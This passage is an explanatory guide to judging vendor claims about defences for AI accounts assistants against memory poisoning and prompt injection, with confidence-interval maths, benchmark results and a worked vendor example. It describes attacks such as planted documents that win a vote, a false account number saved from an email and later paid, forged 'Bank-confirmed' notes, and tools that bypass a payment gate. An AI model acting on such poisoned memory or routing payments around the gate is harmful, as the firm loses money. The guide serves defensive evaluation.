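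A firm might therefore use voting for questions about suppliers and a gate for payments. But if a developer treats an answer that has won a vote as trusted data, an attacker who plants enough documents can get a false account number past the gate. A reviewer can test for this by putting the same dummy account number in ten outside documents, asking the assistant for the number and then requesting a payment to it, which the gate should still refuse.

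## Reading test results and wording the verdict

A reviewer often sees a claim about a defence as one line on a product page, backed by a test report and sometimes a proof. The test and the proof can be sound and still have little to do with Marlow's false account number. Six questions help the reviewer check whether they apply to that case. The order of the questions matters because a success rate means little until the reviewer knows which outcome and which attacker it refers to.

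1. Which outcome does the claim rule out? A good answer names an action and a value, such as "no payment to an account number from an email unless the finance manager has approved that number". If the developer says only "memory attacks", the tests probably lumped several outcomes together, and an average can hide the one the firm cares about.
2. Which attacker does it cover? The developer should list what the attacker can write to, how often they can try and what they learn from each failure. Without such a list, the attacker in the tests was probably an outsider sending a fixed set of texts.
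3. What does the claim trust? Every guarantee depends on some software, people and settings behaving correctly. Louck's depends on the software knowing which channel each text came through, and Louck suggests securing those channels with authenticated connections or signed tool responses. A claim with no listed assumptions still has them, but nobody has written them down.
4. Did the developer prove something about a model of the system or about the running code? A good answer gives the theorem, the product version and the checks that connect the two. "Formally verified" with no further detail usually refers to a simplified design.
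5. What did the developer test it against? The reviewer needs the number of different attacks, the number of repeats, the success rate with the defence off, and whether the attackers could adapt. A lone percentage often comes from old attacks that nobody rewrote for this product.
6. What does it cost in legitimate tasks? The developer should report each kind of task separately, at the same settings as the attack tests. If these results are missing, the strict settings that produced the good security figures may be too inconvenient for daily use.

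### When no attack succeeds

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of $p$ and the developer runs $n$ independent trials. The chance that every attack fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero successes in 60 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and zero in 192 with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

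Louck ran 192 tests of each kind of attack against TMA-NM, with no successes, but gives the upper limit as 2.0%. That figure comes from a two-sided Wilson interval, whose upper end after zero successes is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{192 + 3.84} \approx 2.0\%$$

where $z = 1.96$. A two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions, so its upper end is a little higher. Either figure is fine if the developer says which one it is.

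The formula also shows how many tests are needed to support a claim. To support the claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a developer would have to run about 3,000 independent attacks and see none succeed.

### Repeats of one attack

Most of these calculations go wrong because they assume the trials are independent. If a developer sends the same email 60 times, the result is mainly evidence about that email.

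Das and colleagues did 60 runs for each figure in Trojan Hippo Bench, but used only five attack emails, one per topic. The effective sample size for estimating how well a newly written email would do is therefore closer to five than to 60, and zero successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

The order of the harmless sessions also affected that benchmark's results, so testing many emails against one fixed history could still give an unusual result.

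More runs can give false reassurance. In another study, Louck recorded no successful attacks on TMA-NM in 4,032 runs, which puts the upper limit of the confidence interval for the attack success rate below 0.1%. That interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. The test supplied the correct labels every time, so the result doesn't cover a mail connector that labels outside email as trusted.

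Even if the sampled attacks are independent, the test result applies only to attacks chosen in the same way. A thief who practises on the product will choose attacks differently, as the adaptive tests showed. The chance that the firm loses money next year also depends on whether anyone targets it and how many emails they send, which a laboratory test doesn't measure. So the reviewer shouldn't copy "0.1%" into the firm's risk register as the probability of a fraud.

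### The same test with the defence off

A defence can show a zero attack success rate because the attacks would have failed without it. When Jiang and colleagues ran Trojan Hippo Bench without any defence, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 failed with every form of memory. Any product tested on those two models with those attacks could therefore have reported a perfect score, even if it blocked nothing.

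On GLM-5 with an explicit list of memories, 2 of 20 undefended attacks (10%) succeeded. At that rate, 20 independent attacks would all fail 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$) even if the defence did nothing. Kimi K2.5 with chunk search gave a much more informative test, because 80% of undefended attacks succeeded. In that test, a language model that audited each retrieved memory cut the rate to zero, while a version of A-MemGuard cut it only to 70%.

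In the PerMIT evaluation, the test software itself also tried to pass the attacker's address to the email tool. This tests the gate even when the model ignores the malicious email. A reviewer can do the same by sending a dummy account number, labelled as untrusted, straight to the payment gate.

An average over several models can hide a complete failure on one of them. In Louck's study of 4,032 runs per defence, a language-model judge reduced attack success from 31.2% to 10.6% across eight models. But on GPT-5-chat the judge flagged nothing, so it would not have protected a firm using that model. The reviewer needs the result for the model the firm will run.

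An attack's name doesn't indicate its strength either. Louck's "whitebox" attacker knows how TMA-NM works and adds forged notes such as "Bank-confirmed" to the malicious text. Against undefended agents, these attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time, about half as often as blatant ones (43.8%). A lineage defence stopped all the whitebox attacks but let through 24.4% of the blatant ones, because the whitebox attacks triggered its check for conflicts with a trusted register. The attacker had studied only TMA-NM, so this result is no evidence that the lineage defence resists an attacker who has studied it.

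### Weighting the cost by the firm's own work

An average over task types treats them as equally common, which they rarely are. Das and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of task by its share of the user's work:

$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $u_i$ is the success rate for task type $i$ and $w_i$ is that type's share. They calculated this for three invented users. For one who mainly wanted the assistant to remember things, the best defence was to stop saving memories after the assistant had read the inbox. For one who mainly wanted help with email, storing only the user's own messages was better.

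Suppose 60% of the accounts assistant's work is reading an invoice and paying it in the same session. A policy that blocks all such payments can't score above 40% for this firm, even if it averages 71% in a published table. The firm may still accept the policy if the finance manager can approve the blocked payments quickly, so the reviewer should count tasks that need approval separately from tasks that fail.

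### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, so it can catch gaps that people miss in long proofs. Jiang and colleagues found errors in their own specification of PerMIT while translating it into Lean.

The check covers the theorem as written. Jiang and colleagues say it does not certify that a deployed product matches the mathematical model or that the approver makes good decisions. They also list ten differences between the model in Lean and the design on paper.

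In Lean, a placeholder called `sorry` can stand in for a missing part of a proof, and a report of the proof's axioms shows whether any gaps remain. Jiang and colleagues describe a report that shows none in the proofs of PerMIT's main theorems. The reviewer can ask for this report and have an engineer rebuild the proof from the supplied files. After that, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the product matches the proof, and it can differ in three ways.

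The labels may be wrong, and a theorem about untrusted data doesn't apply to a Marlow email that the software has labelled as trusted. Louck suggests watching the log for an unusual number of trusted entries from one channel, which can be a sign of a faulty label.

An action may bypass the check. The bug in Trojan Hippo Bench's email-search tool allowed this, and a payment script or a second connection to the bank would too.

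A configuration change may also leave a payment tool unprotected. PerMIT's rule about typed or approved values protects only the tools registered as sensitive. Other tools, called data tools, accept anything the planner writes. Suppose an update adds a bulk payment tool and an administrator registers it as a data tool. The planner could then put an account number into a payment without further approval, though the manager had approved the number only for the planner to read. The theorem would still be true, but its protection for payments would not cover the new tool.

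Replacing a model can change how often a defence refuses legitimate values, even if the rules stay the same. When the small model Qwen-3.5-4B was PerMIT's approver, it refused 5% of legitimate values with GPT-5.5 as the agent and 32% with Kimi K2.5. Jiang and colleagues advise testing a small approver with the exact model and software it will run alongside, so the firm should repeat its tests after an upgrade.

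### A vendor claim from start to finish

Suppose a vendor offers the firm an invented product, Tallyguard 2.3, that "blocks 99.8% of memory attacks, provably secure". The two halves don't fit together, because a system that was provably secure against these attacks wouldn't let 0.2% of them through. The reviewer suspects that they describe different parts of the product, and asks for:

- every attack text in the test, with the result of each run
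- the results of the same attacks with Tallyguard switched off
- the theorem, its assumptions and the software version it describes
- a list of every tool that can move money, and the default settings
- the results on legitimate tasks at those settings.

According to the documents, Tallyguard has a filter that screens new notes and a gate in front of the payment tool. The 99.8% figure comes from a test of the filter with the gate turned off, and the proof covers only the gate.

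In the filter test, 2 of 1,000 runs succeeded. But the vendor used 50 emails and ran each one 20 times, and both successes came from the same email. Counting emails instead of runs, 1 of 50 got through at least once. The 3/n rule applies only when nothing gets through, so the reviewer uses the version for one success:

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

With $n = 50$, this gives an upper limit of about 9%. The reviewer then reads the emails and finds that 44 contain commands and only six are plausible statements of fact like the Marlow email. One of those six got through, which gives an upper limit of about 58% for that kind of email. Six emails are too few to support any useful promise about the Marlow fraud.

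With Tallyguard off, the attack succeeded in 40 of the 1,000 runs, so 96% of attacks failed without the filter. Tallyguard reduced the successes from 40 to 2, or by 95%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much less impressive than a 99.8% block rate sounds.

The gate is more promising. The theorem is that no payment uses an account number labelled untrusted unless the manager has approved that number. But the reviewer finds two problems in the settings. By default, Tallyguard trusts email from anyone in the address book, so it would label an account number as trusted even if it came from a thief who had broken into Marlow's mailbox. And a tool for uploading batches of payments connects to the bank without passing through the gate.

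The firm turns off address-book trust and removes the batch tool's access to the bank. The reviewer sends a dummy account number from an address-book contact, lets the assistant save it and requests a payment in a later session. The gate blocks the payment. The reviewer repeats the test for every way that email can reach the notes, and then replays 60 ordinary payments from the previous month. Of these, 52 go through unattended, 7 wait for the manager's approval and 1 fails because the gate can't read a reformatted account number.

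The reviewer's verdict is:

> Based on the vendor's proof and our own tests, Tallyguard 2.3 will not let the assistant pay an account number taken from an email unless the finance manager approves that number, as long as address-book trust stays off, outside email keeps its untrusted label, and the batch tool has no access to the bank.

The reviewer leaves the 99.8% out of the verdict because the firm isn't relying on the filter. The verdict also doesn't guarantee that an approved number is correct, so the firm still requires the manager to phone the supplier. When the vendor releases version 2.4, the reviewer will have to repeat the tests before applying the verdict to it.

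### Common phrasings

The table gives the most that each phrase supports without further evidence.

| Phrase | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "Blocks 99.8% of attacks" | That share of the attempts in one test failed, including any that would have failed without the defence |
| "No successful attacks" | The success rate for similar attacks is probably below 3/n, if the n trials were independent |
| "Tested against adaptive attackers" | Somebody changed the attacks, though perhaps only once and without seeing the results |
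| "Provably secure" | A stated property holds in a stated model, under certain assumptions |
| "Machine-checked" | The steps of the proof are valid, but the product may still differ from the model |
| "No loss of utility" | The tasks in the test still worked, possibly with extra approvals |
| "A human approves every payment" | The software asks a person, who may or may not check the account number |

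### Official and industry guidance

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warns security professionals against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older and more familiar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database always treat the input as data. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way.

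He therefore advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary code that restricts what the system can do, rather than concentrate on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't pay the firm's suppliers, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Whole-session labelling applies much the same rule and has the same drawback for a firm that receives invoices by email.

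David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. He says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. His post is about injected instructions, which the Marlow email doesn't contain, but a restriction on payments works equally well against false facts.

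OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI06. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes the central problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry covers poisoned document stores, memories and context windows, and includes false knowledge as well as hidden triggers. The Marlow email falls within it. A vendor who says that a product "addresses ASI06" has named the type of threat without stating how much protection the product gives. Palo Alto Networks itself uses the list in its guide to promote its own security product.

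OWASP's software for this entry relies more on detection than the NCSC post recommends. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source program that uses detectors and a policy file to check everything an agent reads from or writes to memory. One check compares entries with saved SHA-256 hashes to find changes made outside the normal route. This would reveal an intruder's direct edits to the notes, but it would miss Marlow's false number, because the assistant saves that number by the normal route and the hash would match.

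The two approaches overlap, since the NCSC post also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may give the firm early warning. The disagreement is mainly about what should protect the firm when a detector misses an attack. David C wants fixed limits on the agent's actions, and the failure rates that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own systems support his view.

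A reviewer can check whether a product relies on prevention or detection by switching off its detectors in a test environment and requesting the dummy payment again. If the payment now goes through, the product was relying on detection, even if it is marketed as prevention.
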